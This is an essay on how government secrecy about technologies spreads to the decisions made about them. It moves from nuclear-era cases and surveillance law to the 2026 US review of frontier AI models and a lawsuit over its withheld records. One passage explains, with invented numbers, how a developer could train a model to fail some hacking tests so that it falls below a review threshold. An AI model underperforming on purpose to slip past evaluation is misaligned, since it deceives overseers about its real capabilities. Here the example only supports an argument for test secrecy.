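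In *Pentagon tries to hide its unclassified records*, Lauren Harper warned that the proposal could keep everyday paperwork secret for longer than classified documents. She overstated its scope by saying it covers all controlled unclassified information, since the draft requires a finding about vulnerability. Her point about time is stronger, because the draft puts no time limit on the Secretary's power to withhold, even though agencies are supposed to set a date or event for lifting controls.

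In *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department's proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026), a large group of press and civil liberties organisations argued that the Defense Secretary's discretion would replace independent oversight by the courts. Requesters could presumably still sue, but a judge would have less to review if the law let the Secretary weigh harm against the public interest.

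The department had asked for a similar exemption every year since 2015, and Congress had so far refused every time, according to *DoD Again Presses for New FOIA Exemption* (Aftergood, 2021). The 2021 version covered military tactics and critical infrastructure, among other things, and the department promised not to apply it broadly to subjects such as acquisitions, disciplinary matters and the mistreatment of prisoners. Its 2026 draft and the accompanying explanation contain no such promise.

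The department sent its new proposal late, ten days after the armed services committees of both chambers had reported their versions of the annual defence bill on 15 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its bill on 22 July, but the Senate had failed to bring its own to the floor. POGO (2026) wrote on 18 September that the two chambers were about to negotiate a final text. Congress had not enacted the proposal by then, but it could still have entered the law through those talks.

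The department's repeated requests show that it has wanted a broader exemption for years, but not that officials who found classification too strict put the same information under an unclassified label instead. Establishing that would require tracing particular kinds of records through a change in the rules.

### What pushes back

Secrecy is expensive, but the official who classifies information does not pay to store it or to clear the people who need to read it. The government estimated its own costs, excluding the CIA's, at roughly $2.7 billion in 1995, and contractors' costs added more than $2.9 billion. The system has kept growing despite the expense. By 2017 the government's estimate was nearly seven times its 1995 figure, although the two estimates do not cover the same activities.

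The need to share information is a stronger restraint because secrecy gets in the way of the agencies' own work. In 1970, a Pentagon task force warned that classifying technical information could do more harm than good by stifling criticism. After the attacks of 2001, the 9/11 Commission objected to rules that assumed the risk of disclosure outweighed the benefits of wider sharing. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported the same complaint in a memo that blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission. The next month, *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (Federal News Network, 2026) described an effort to manage a growing volume of classified material.

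But an agency can share information without making it public. It can meet most of its own need to share by giving more people security clearances or connecting more secure networks, and then more people work where secrecy is the default.

Lawsuits can force agencies to release secret information. In Issues in Science and Technology's *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a 1999 review of Moynihan's book on secrecy, Steven Aftergood gave three examples from the 1990s: the total intelligence budget, the VENONA messages and a CIA inspector general's report on the Bay of Pigs. Agencies had resisted each release, and each followed a long campaign by a public interest group that sued or threatened to sue. Such campaigns are slow and depend on someone knowing what to ask for. Agencies can also stall them by delaying their responses. Aftergood found in 2021 that some requests to the Defense Intelligence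 Agency had been waiting since 2005.

Leaders release secrets when it suits them, sometimes through the anonymous leaks that the Moynihan Commission described. Some officials may have leaked this way while condemning leaks in public. A president can release secrets openly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, reported fears that Donald Trump's appointee Bill Pulte would expose intelligence secrets.

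Selective release is a poor remedy for overclassification, even though it slightly reduces the number of secrets. If the Air Force publishes the trials in which a jammer worked but withholds the trials in rain, where it failed, the public has more information but a worse understanding of the jammer. The Air Force can mislead people this way only because the other results are secret, so selective release also gives leaders a reason to keep secrecy rules broad.

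### Endless growth or a stable excess

Only some of these mechanisms would make secrecy grow indefinitely. Unequal penalties lead officials to set their threshold for secrecy too low, but the threshold stays the same unless the penalties change, so the share of needless secrets would remain roughly constant. Copying slows once nearly every document in a workplace is classified. Compensation and new control labels have no such limit, because each leak gives agencies a reason to tighten the rules, and they seldom relax them after a year without leaks.

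The total also depends on how quickly the government releases old records. If officials create N classified pages a year and release a share d of the stock each year, the stock stops growing when it reaches

N / d

If officials classify 100 million new pages a year and release 5 per cent of the stock annually, the stock levels off at two billion pages. Doubling the release rate would halve that, even if officials kept classifying as before. If they write more every year, the stock will keep rising without any change in their classification habits.

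The available figures look more like a stable excess of secrecy than runaway growth. The number of control markings fell slightly between 1971 and 1997. Weinstein's review of Moynihan's 1998 book mentions about three million people whom the government vetted for access to secrets. Hathaway's figure for 2019 is about 40 per cent higher, after two decades that included the response to the 2001 attacks. Neither of these two counts measures how much is secret, so this evidence is only suggestive.

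Secrecy has also contracted, as Aftergood noted in a review correcting Moynihan's claim that the system showed no sign of receding. Under Clinton's 1995 order, agencies had declassified 400 million pages in two years, about a fifth of the backlog. The Department of Energy had opened some 70 categories of information after its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, began an openness initiative in 1993. A determined president and cabinet secretary had raised the release rate, which is consistent with the model, but they had done much less to change the penalties facing people who mark new documents.

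This episode is evidence against Weber's claim that bureaucracies always tend towards secrecy. The executive branch began most of the reforms, while Congress, which on Weber's account should have wanted the information, opposed several of them. Majorities in both houses voted in 1997 against disclosing the total intelligence budget, and a 1998 law suspended automatic declassification for at least several months. Bureaucracies may tend towards secrecy, but not always, and legislators do not reliably oppose it.

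A president's support for openness is not enough by itself to reduce secrecy. Aftergood (2011) recalled that advocates expected sharp reductions when Obama made openness a trademark of his new administration. At the end of his second term, agencies were still reporting tens of millions of derivative classification decisions a year.

Secrecy can also spread to new subjects without increasing the total amount of classified material. If the Air Force released old reports on obsolete jammers as fast as it classified new legal opinions on when to use the current ones, the number of secret pages would stay the same. The public would know less about important decisions, even with more information about old equipment.

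## When secrecy about a technology reached decisions about it

Secrecy about a technology can come to hide the decisions people make about it. To help judge whether this happened in a particular case, we can ask what the narrow secret was, what else the government withheld, and whether the original reason for secrecy covered the additional material. American nuclear history is the best place to ask these questions because the law protected nuclear information unusually broadly and investigators have since opened many of the files.

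### The plutonium injections

Although the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made Restricted Data secret from the moment it was created, it required the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) not to keep secret anything it could publish without harming national security. When the AEC replaced the Army's Manhattan Project in January 1947, it took over reports by doctors who had injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. The project needed this information to set safety limits for its workers.

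In 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to investigate. *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter of its 1995 report, describes an early attempt to release a report on two of the patients. Hymer Friedell, who had been the Manhattan Project's deputy medical director, recommended releasing it in December 1946 because it contained nothing that the declassification guide protected. Two months later an AEC declassification officer rejected the idea. He thought the report's coldly scientific tone would have a very poor effect on the public, and that without proof of consent the government could face "a devastating lawsuit".

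On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood turned this reaction into a general rule. In a memorandum quoted in the Institute of Medicine's *Improving the Presumptive Disability Decision-Making Process for Veterans* (2008), he told the AEC to release no document on human experiments that might have "adverse effects on public opinion or result in legal suits". Staff were to mark such documents Secret.

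The technical secret was how to make plutonium and build a bomb with it. A report on how quickly two patients excreted plutonium revealed neither. In July 1947, the heads of the biology and health divisions at Argonne, one of the AEC's own laboratories, said that releasing the reports would not harm the national interest. A committee of Manhattan Project scientists had already advised in 1945 that all medical research and health studies be released at once unless they contained some other secret.

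This use of secrecy predated the AEC. The Manhattan Project's security manual had allowed officials to classify information to protect the government's prestige, and presidents did not limit classification to national security until 1951. ACHRE acknowledged that some officials may have believed bad publicity would itself endanger national security. But at the time, the AEC was telling the public that it kept secrets only for national security.

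The AEC also made the worst experiments the hardest to declassify. In 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that experiments must offer patients some hope of benefit, and that doctors must certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. The AEC used the same conditions to decide which old experiments it could declassify. None of the 17 plutonium injections carried out before Wilson's letters met these conditions, so the reports stayed secret. Few researchers saw the new conditions, so secrecy also covered the policy meant to protect patients.

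The rule soon spread to other health information. By May 1947 declassification staff were applying it to routine medical checks on workers, until an Army colonel told them it covered only experiments that deliberately put material into the body. In September the AEC's acting medical adviser proposed marking as Confidential every document that described a known medical or public health hazard. Harold Hodge, a pharmacologist, complained in 1948 that a chapter he had reviewed contained no human experiments unless measuring a man's height counted as one. The AEC's insurance staff also reviewed medical reports and warned that one "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees.

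This expansion was later partly reversed. By 1955 the AEC classified less than 5 per cent of its medical research, and ACHRE found very few human experiments after about 1950 whose existence was officially secret. Policy discussions stayed closed for longer. In 1953 the Secretary of Defense issued rules for human experiments in a secret memorandum. Officials also told researchers to keep some unclassified findings from the press.

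### The hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test. For the next four months a small group of officials and scientists argued over whether to respond by developing the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs.

The AEC's General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six members wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

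All eight members asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy. The statement could say that the bomb's main fuel would be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and describe how destructive the bomb would be. It did not need to explain how to ignite the fuel, or mention that ignition would probably require tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen. The scientists who best understood the design thought the decision could be discussed publicly without revealing how the bomb would work.

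Truman instead wanted to keep the whole question secret. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described the results in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Bundy agreed that the government was right to hide exactly what American scientists did not yet know about making the bomb. But George Kennan, the State Department's senior adviser on the policy, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had or how powerful they were, and never asked.

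*The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) recounts how the public learned of the hydrogen bomb by accident. In a television debate on 1 November 1949, Senator Edwin Johnson argued that there was not too much atomic secrecy. He complained that scientists were eager to reveal the "big secret", a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Almost nobody noticed his remark until the Washington Post reported it on 18 November.

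Truman was furious, and the publicity made him hurry. The AEC's commissioners cited the prospect of public discussion as a reason for an early decision, according to a document in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. On 31 January 1950 Truman approved work on the bomb after a seven-minute meeting. When the AEC's chairman objected, Truman said there had been so much excited talk since Johnson's remark that he had no alternative. He also secretly ordered the AEC to release no more official information on the subject without his approval.

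Fear of helping the Soviet Union justified keeping the hydrogen bomb's design secret, but it was a weak reason to hide the debate over whether to build it. An open debate would have shown Stalin that American scientists thought the bomb might work. His own scientists already knew of the possibility, partly from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Bundy found no sign that they hesitated to pursue it.

How much harm the secrecy did is harder to judge. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly on the evidence he had, but that nobody had shown him a third option, an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban hydrogen bomb tests. Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing one, but they respected the secrecy rules and did not lobby for their idea, and there is no record that anyone asked them to develop it. Still, Bundy gave more weight to fear of the Soviet Union than to secrecy. Wellerstein adds that Congress and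 the public strongly favoured the bomb, so an open debate might have ended in the same decision. The leak was a poor substitute for such a debate, because people learned about a terrifying weapon without seeing the advisers' report against it.

### An accident report

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge, who therefore treated the government's negligence as proven. An appeals court agreed with him.

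The Supreme Court overturned these rulings in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It reasoned that a report on this flight might well mention the secret equipment. It held that a court should not insist on reading a document, even in private, if there was a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The Court also saw nothing to suggest that the equipment had caused the crash. It thought the widows should have accepted the Air Force's offer to let them question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified. The widows settled for 75 per cent of the original award.

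In 2000 Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, found the declassified report through an internet search. In *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, Fisher told the Senate that neither the report nor the survivors' statements contained secrets about the equipment. The report did record what the widows needed to know, which was that the Air Force had failed to make changes it had ordered to reduce the aircraft's risk of engine fires.

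The families went back to court, alleging that the Air Force had deceived the judges in 1953. The Supreme Court refused to hear them in 2003, and a district court dismissed their case. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005). To prove fraud on a court, the families needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional and egregious misconduct. The Air Force had objected to disclosing the aircraft's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance", and Aldisert thought "its" could naturally refer to the bomber. The report discussed how the bomber worked, so the Air Force's claim could have been true. The Supreme Court declined to review this decision in 2006.

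The courts rejected the charge of fraud without finding that the report had contained secrets worth protecting. Aldisert mentioned three details that might have been sensitive: the squadron's name, the need for an aircraft able to drop bombs, and an altitude of 20,000 feet or more. He added that fifty years later a judge could hardly tell what would have interested a Soviet spy. Fisher replied that the Air Force could have blacked out these details and released the rest.

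Fisher's argument is stronger. In 1953 the justices stressed the secret equipment, but the interpretation that clears the Air Force of fraud treats the workings of the whole bomber as secret. The Soviet Union had already captured B-29s during the war and copied them. Some American improvements may still have deserved protection, but an engineer could have separated those from the cause of the fire.

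The courts still disagree about how to separate such facts. In the Supreme Court's *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a prisoner at Guantánamo wanted evidence from two CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The government conceded that his treatment was no longer classified but said that confirming the prison's location would harm national security. The majority ended the case. Justice Kagan accepted that the location was secret but would have let him ask about his treatment without naming a country. Justice Gorsuch, who also dissented, cited *Reynolds* as a warning that the government can use secrecy to hide negligence, according to Law & Crime.

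### The telephone records

The government kept secret how it interpreted a public law to justify collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the FBI ask a special surveillance court for an order to obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Most readers would have taken this to mean the records of suspects and perhaps their contacts. In 2006 the government persuaded the court that nearly everyone's records were relevant, arguing that analysts needed the whole collection to find unknown connections between a few suspects. The National Security Agency then collected data on most domestic calls, including the numbers and times but not the conversations.

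The government had good reason to hide which telephone numbers it was searching and how its analysts worked. It also kept secret the legal interpretation that determined the size of the programme. Members of Congress could receive classified briefings, but the House intelligence committee did not share a written explanation with all members before they voted to renew the law in 2011. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that year that Americans would be shocked to learn how the government read the law, but secrecy rules stopped them from explaining why.

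In June 2013 the Guardian published a court order that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, had leaked. The surveillance court did not issue a full opinion explaining its reading of the law until that August, seven years after it first approved the agency's bulk collection of phone records. The government published its own legal argument the same month without naming any suspects.

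Disclosing this interpretation is unlikely to have done much harm. The best defence of the earlier secrecy is that nobody could describe the interpretation without revealing roughly what the agency was doing, and terrorists who learned that it kept everyone's records might have stopped using telephones. But they already had reason to fear that the police could obtain their call records. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, also reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

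Once the interpretation was public, other people could review it. One federal judge upheld the programme in December 2013. The next month, the oversight board concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorise it. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme went beyond the law, and Congress voted to end bulk collection under Section 215 a few weeks later.

### The Smyth Report

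The American atomic bomb project was highly secret, but it also produced an early example of narrow secrecy. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army published a history of the project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. It explained the physics of a chain reaction, the main ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and how the government had organised the work.

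Smyth had started writing in 1944, with the approval of General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Under written rules, he could include a fact only if it helped readers understand the project. Competent scientists also had to know it already or be able to work it out soon, unless it had little bearing on making a bomb. He left out most of the chemistry and engineering, and he never mentioned implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives that made the Nagasaki bomb work.

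In his preface, Smyth argued that citizens were responsible for the nation's policy and could decide wisely only if they were informed. Groves also had a more practical motive for releasing the report, because thousands of scientists were about to return to their universities and he needed to tell them what they could discuss. Everything in the report was open to discussion, but he warned that anyone who disclosed more could be prosecuted.

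The report did help the Soviet Union, which printed 30,000 copies of a translation. It showed which methods of producing bomb material had worked, so Soviet scientists could avoid some dead ends. A sentence in the first edition also suggested that by-products of fission could shut down a reactor. The American publisher's edition left it out, but the Soviet translators noticed the omission and restored it. The damage was probably limited, because spies had already given Moscow much more detailed information, including the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

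The Smyth Report shows that a government can explain a dangerous technology without publishing its blueprints. It is weaker evidence that narrow secrecy lets the public share in decisions, because it was published after Truman had used the bomb. Officials also lost track of what the report had disclosed. In the 1949 television debate, Senator Johnson and a former Manhattan Project security officer called the use of radioactive material as a weapon a top military secret, but Wellerstein notes that the report had discussed it four years earlier.

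### Civilian reactors

A much larger release of nuclear information followed over the next decade. According to *Security Classification of Information*, leading Manhattan Project scientists wrote the first rules for declassification, which Truman approved. The AEC then worked with Britain and Canada to decide what all three could release, and by 1950 it had declassified much of the science of small research reactors.

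Companies suspected that the AEC was still keeping valuable discoveries secret. Physics Today's *AEC Group Reports* (1951) describes the first findings of an outside committee, drawn from engineering societies and the business press, that investigated this. Its working group searched classified patent files and studied the technology for separating uranium with magnets. It did not find a "huge amount" of useful information still secret in either area. This is good evidence from outsiders who could see the files, but it covers only two areas, and they were looking for information useful to industry rather than to voters.

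In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and strengthened the Atomic Energy Commission's duty to declassify. At a conference in Geneva the next year, American, Soviet and other scientists exchanged results that their governments had recently kept secret. Within a few years most of the science and engineering of civilian power reactors was public. Weapon designs, submarine reactors and most methods for enriching uranium stayed secret.

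The United States published the chemistry for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, which power companies expected to need. India later used the same process to obtain plutonium for the nuclear device it tested in 1974. India had capable chemists and might have developed the process anyway, but the case shows that a government can keep too little secret.

Although the AEC had made reactor science public, it did not always publish what it learned about the dangers. In 1965 it decided not to publish an updated study of what a severe reactor accident could do. The work suggested that the worst case could kill about 45,000 people, and the AEC feared that critics would use the figures against nuclear power. It released the papers only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

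### The openness programme of the 1990s

The Department of Energy had inherited the AEC's weapons work. Hazel O'Leary began her openness initiative there in December 1993 by revealing that the United States had conducted 204 unannounced nuclear tests. She also disclosed how much plutonium the country had made for weapons.

In 1995 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, gave the Department of Energy's openness effort its best-known slogan, "high fences around narrow areas". It recommended that the department guard weapon designs and similar information more strictly and declassify most of the rest. In 1997 the Moynihan Commission also argued for fewer secrets.

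The Department of Energy also made its decisions easier to check. In January 1996 it published a list of everything that it and its predecessors had declassified since 1946. It argued that declassification was essential for letting foreign inspectors into its facilities, which would build trust between countries. The Openness Advisory Panel, a group of outside advisers convened in July 1996, reviewed the department's classification policy and its other efforts at openness in *Responsible Openness*.

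The department released more information, but it did not protect its most sensitive secrets as well as it had promised. In 1999 a presidential advisory panel condemned security at its weapons laboratories, after a congressional committee concluded that China had stolen information about American warheads. The most serious suspected loss happened before O'Leary took office, so it does not show that openness caused espionage. But there is no good evidence that releasing other files had yet made the warhead designs safer.

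In 1998 Congress required agencies to check old files for nuclear weapons information before releasing them, and reviewers later found some in records that were already public. This was a good reason for care, but officials then became cautious about other subjects too. By 2006 they were blacking out Cold War missile counts that the government had published decades earlier. Even so, the 204 tests and the plutonium figures remained public.

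### What made narrow secrecy hold

In all three cases, technical experts helped decide what could be public. They could explain why the shape of an explosive charge was sensitive and the physics of a chain reaction was not. At the AEC in the 1940s, by contrast, public relations and insurance staff helped decide whether to release medical reports. They judged whether a report would cause trouble, which has little to do with whether it would help an enemy.

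Expert judgment alone did not keep secrecy narrow. Oppenheimer's committee proposed a sensible boundary for secrecy about the hydrogen bomb, but Truman did not use it. Secrecy stayed narrow where someone with authority also wanted the information released. Groves wanted to control what returning scientists said, the AEC wanted companies to build reactors, and O'Leary wanted to restore trust in her department. None of these motives applied to the 1965 accident study, which the AEC withheld.

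Defining exactly what should stay secret may also reveal some of it. An article in Physics Today warned in 1950 that this was unavoidable. The first three guides to declassifying nuclear weapons information, issued between 1946 and 1950, stayed secret until 1995. Smyth partly avoided the problem by describing what was open rather than what was secret, and the Department of Energy's list of past declassifications did the same. This approach works less well for a technical secret whose existence is itself sensitive, but it is easy to apply to a policy question.

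### The cases that come to light

Each of these cases is public because someone leaked a document, sued, searched an archive or chose openness, so they are not a random sample of how governments handle technology. People are more likely to leak or sue over secrecy that hides a scandal than over secrecy that justifiably protects a delivery schedule.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government extends secrecy about technologies to related matters 100 times, and that 30 of these extensions are unjustified. If the public eventually learns of half the unjustified extensions and a tenth of the justified ones, it will know of 15 unjustified extensions and seven justified ones. About 68 per cent of the extensions it knows about will be unjustified, compared with 30 per cent of all extensions, and it will still not know about the other 15 unjustified ones.

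The known cases therefore probably make secrecy about decisions seem justified less often than it is, but they also understate how often it has happened. In late 1993 Congress's auditors knew of 13 occasions when the government had secretly released radiation into the environment. ACHRE reports that the Defense and Energy departments found far more when they searched their records.

The successes of openness may make narrow secrecy look safer than it is, because governments usually announce declassifications, while foreign laboratories that benefit from them have no reason to say so. Most of the failures of secrecy are also old. The AEC hid its medical reports before presidents restricted classification to national security and before Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act. Those reforms probably help, but both had been in force for decades when the government kept its interpretation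 of Section 215 secret.

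## A test in 2026: the unpublished US framework for reviewing AI models

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed an order for a government review of the most capable AI models before their release. The order classified one part of the review, the tests of how well a model can hack. By November the government was also refusing to release the review's rules, the names of the organisations that get early access to the models, and its only record on the legal authority for the scheme. Within three months of the first request, a lawsuit had made the government list what it was withholding, whereas historians waited decades to see what the Atomic Energy Commission had withheld.

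### What the order classified

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" that measures what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether each model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

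The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It would let a developer ask whether a model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company received it. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that would use the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order stated that it did not authorise the government to require a licence for releasing a model.

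The word "classified" applies only to the first task. The order mentions confidentiality and nondisclosure when it describes the framework, but as conditions on the government's access to a company's model. These conditions protect the model, and the order does not settle whether the rules for reviewing it should be public. It is also unclear whether the threshold is secret or only the tests behind it. Either way, the secret part was fairly narrow, because the public could have learned, without seeing any test questions, who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can object.

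### The pause in test reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to stop publishing reports on the models it examined while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, whose unnamed sources identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, replying that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

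The pause was partial. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists assessments of three Chinese models released after the instruction: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It lists none of American models from those months. But the CAISI assessments it lists from the year before were also of Chinese models, so it is impossible to tell from the list how many reports the instruction stopped.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project with the British government's AI testers, dealt with hacking, which is also the subject of the classified tests. Officials evidently do not think that every published finding about a model's hacking ability is dangerous. But this was an easy case, because Kimi K3's developer was about to let anyone download the model, so hackers could soon have tested it themselves, and the report revealed no American company's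 confidential information. A foreign intelligence service could use reports on unreleased American models to learn which one was most worth stealing.

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China's Communist Party, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's AI plan had called for CAISI to publish such findings where appropriate. Fear of cyberattacks would not explain this gap, because a report that a chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre does not help anyone break into a computer. However, Khanna was relying on press reports, and CAISI, which had lost two directors since April, one after four days, may not have run those tests.

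### A framework for invited companies

Officials were already making decisions about particular models before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to a letter from five Democratic senators (U.S. Senate, 2026), the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The department restored access for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to a new model after talks with the administration.

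On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official conceded that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

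Some details leaked almost immediately. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers only closed models (ones users cannot download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios also reported that the government would hold a model in a high-security environment during the review, log everyone who used it, and restrict access even for the company's own employees. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

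If these accounts are right, much of the framework is ordinary procedure. The security measures might interest a thief, but only if the document describes them in far more detail than the leaks did. A vague definition of which models are covered is a reason to publish it, because companies can hardly tell from a phrase like "state-of-the-art" whether they need to plan for a month's delay.

### Thirty records

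On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked for the same records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House had launched in July for reports of software flaws. If the agencies could not release a document in full, Protect Democracy (2026) asked them to state how much of it was exempt and where the exempt material was.

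ONCD answered that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) said that the group did not want classified information and was not asking for the tests or the thresholds. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the court to make the agencies hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of September. The memorandum argued that developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so each delay meant that another model would pass through a review nobody outside could examine.

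The government's first response came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, but it did not include the framework itself. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished at the speed but subtitled his article "Very partly". On 15 September Protect Democracy told the court that it had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records on legal authority.

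On 30 October, ONCD replied for all four agencies and refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that ONCD refused despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a website that follows AI lawsuits and incidents, describes ONCD's letter and its index of the records.

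| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 e-mails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (company confidences) |

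The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, or the document may quote something from the classified tests. The government may also have classified it after the request arrived, which the 2009 order on classification allows only document by document and with a senior official personally involved. According to Bot Mutiny, ONCD wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase matches none of the order's three levels of damage. The mismatch may only be loose drafting, but the level is one of the few things about a classified document that an outsider can check.

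The other grounds for withholding the framework also have weaknesses. For Exemption 3, ONCD relied on a 2015 law that protects technical information about cyber threats and defences when companies share it with the government. But officials wrote the framework, and most of what has leaked from it concerns procedure. Courts have been reluctant to extend Exemption 5 to a policy an agency has adopted. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described what the companies saw on 4 August as the "current draft", so the government could argue that the 31 July version was not final. The government also claimed the presidential communications privilege, which can cover a whole document, final or not. But officials showed the framework to companies with their own interests in the outcome, which makes it harder to defend as private advice to a president.

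ONCD said it could not separate out any part of the records for release. Security concerns alone are unlikely to explain this for the framework, because the published order had already announced the 30-day period, the trusted partners and the voluntary basis of the scheme, and the framework almost certainly repeats some of these details. A privilege covering the whole document would be a better explanation.

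The draft order is a more ordinary case, because the usual argument for private deliberation applies to lawyers' comments on a draft. Surprisingly, ONCD listed this draft, written nine days before Trump signed the order, as its only record on legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE. The government may need little authority to invite companies to volunteer, but if it has no fuller legal explanation, that would be useful for Congress to know. ONCD also listed no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

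The dates of the 28 messages show that officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework's date. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds.

### Reasons to keep it private

The White House said little publicly about why it would not publish the framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggested that some of the secrecy might be unavoidable, which is clearly right for the tests themselves.

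Suppose the NSA sets a model 200 hacking tasks and reviews any model that completes at least 120 (both numbers are invented). A developer whose model completes 125 could train it to fail six of them, avoid the review and release a model almost as dangerous. A developer that does not know the threshold has to guess how many tasks its model should fail, and if it does not know the tasks either, it cannot easily choose which ones. A foreign government that saw the tasks could also train its own models on them, or work out which attacks the NSA fears most.

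This argument is a good reason to keep the tasks and the threshold secret, but a weak reason to keep the framework secret. The leading developers have the strongest motive to cheat, and they are the companies that officials invited to read the framework. If it contains the threshold, the government has shown it to the wrong people. If it doesn't, publishing it would not help anyone cheat. Even if the government trusts those companies and is worried about foreign readers, it could publish the document with the sensitive lines blacked out.

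The case for keeping the partners' names private is better. ONCD said it took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. If the government made such lists public, competitors could use them to poach customers, and companies might stop supplying them. Publishing the names could also create a security risk, because every trusted partner has early access to a model that may be unusually good at finding flaws in software. A criminal who knew all the names could look for the partner with the weakest defences, perhaps a small hospital or a local water company, and use its account.

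That reason applies to the partners' identities, but not to how the government chooses them. If the government published a rule that partners must run critical infrastructure and pass a security inspection, a criminal could not use it to learn which hospital to attack. But a company that had been turned down could see whether the government had applied the rule fairly.

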